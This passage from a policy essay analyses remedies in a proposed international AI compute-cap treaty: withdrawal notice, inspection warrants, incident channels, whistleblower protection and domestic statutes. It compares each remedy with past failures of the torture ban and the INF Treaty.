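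Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, based on the shortest time anyone has taken to complete a frontier data centre. His example is a country outside the treaty that has just begun to build one. A party that cheats in an existing data centre would not need four months. A week's notice would suit this crisis better, but any country could then leave whenever the limit became inconvenient.

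A government in this position would probably start in secret, get a legal opinion to reassure its staff, and withdraw only after a leak. Open withdrawal would warn the rival, and the government may not be sure enough of its evidence to publish it.

### What treaty drafters propose

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. Drafters and verification researchers have since proposed remedies for several failures of the torture ban and the INF Treaty.

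| Remedy | Past failure it addresses | Cost | Why it may not bind in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on computing power | Lawyers' narrow reading of "severe" pain | Blocks some harmless models | A secret run ignores it |
| Notice period | North Korea's immediate exit from the NPT | Holds a country back while a rival moves | The country can cheat while it waits |
| Inspection | Russian missile tests after INF inspections had ended | Exposes commercial and military secrets | The accused can refuse |
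| Incident channel | An INF commission that did not meet for 16 years | May reveal how advanced each side is | Nobody believes a denial |
| Protected disclosure | Soviet scientists with no independent body to tell | Leaks and false reports | Informants look like traitors |
| Domestic statute | A 2005 law that held the military, but not the CIA, to the Army Field Manual | Less room to react to a new threat | A president may claim wartime powers |

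A numerical limit is hard to reinterpret, but it becomes less effective as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years, a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁴ operations using only about 1.2 × 10²², close to the level at which monitoring begins. The draft therefore also restricts research. Those restrictions are much harder to check because AI research needs relatively few chips, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes.

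The weakest part of Scher and colleagues' draft is its inspection rule. A country must open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the treaty's council agrees unanimously. The council begins with two members, the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests warrants from an international judge whom the host country has accepted beforehand. This is better because a government consents before it has anything to hide. It could still refuse to admit the inspectors, but other governments would then know much more than they knew about the 9M729 in 2014.

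Finke compares withdrawal clauses with other ways of ending a treaty and thinks clauses based on "extraordinary events" protect sovereignty well but do not reliably show whether the danger has changed. He would include one only because a country outside the treaty might be able to build frontier AI. His treaty would end after five years unless the parties agreed on when to relax its limits or extended it by two years. A fixed end date lets an unhappy government leave lawfully, but developers could prepare to race as the date approached.

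Incident channels require the least from governments. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, the US and China announced no starting date when they agreed on their channel in September 2026. Trump said then that he was "not looking to open it up", referring to sharing with China in general, and the race model gives his caution some support. The channel would be most useful if it carried evidence that a site was complying without revealing how good the site's models were. Even that might fail in the 60% case, since Russia used the INF Treaty's official forum to deny its violation.

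Protecting people who report violations matters more for AI than it did for missiles, because so little AI work is visible from outside. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, governments may not punish these people, confidentiality agreements cannot stop them from reporting, and other countries must offer them and their families asylum. The draft does not require paying informants, which could look like bribing citizens to betray their country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers how a government might block or alter reports. It proposes that every employee spend equal time with the inspectors, so that nobody can tell who talked. Reports could describe a violation but could not include a company's models, data or code.

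Domestic laws can open internal use of AI to review. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers should report what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is responsible. Some of this could go into the private reports to regulators that laws in California, New York and the European Union are beginning to require. But these laws target companies and would probably do little to restrain a government's own classified project. The 2015 interrogation statute is a better model for that because it binds the government itself.

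No treaty can stop a government that has decided to break it, but a secret project needs staff. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom only hundreds are critical. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes that world leaders declare, before any crisis, that joining a covert project is a serious offence even if a superior orders it. In 2002, by contrast, the OLC assured American interrogators that their methods were legal. A president could withdraw the declaration in an emergency, but the few hundred critical researchers would then know what he was asking them to do, and some might refuse.
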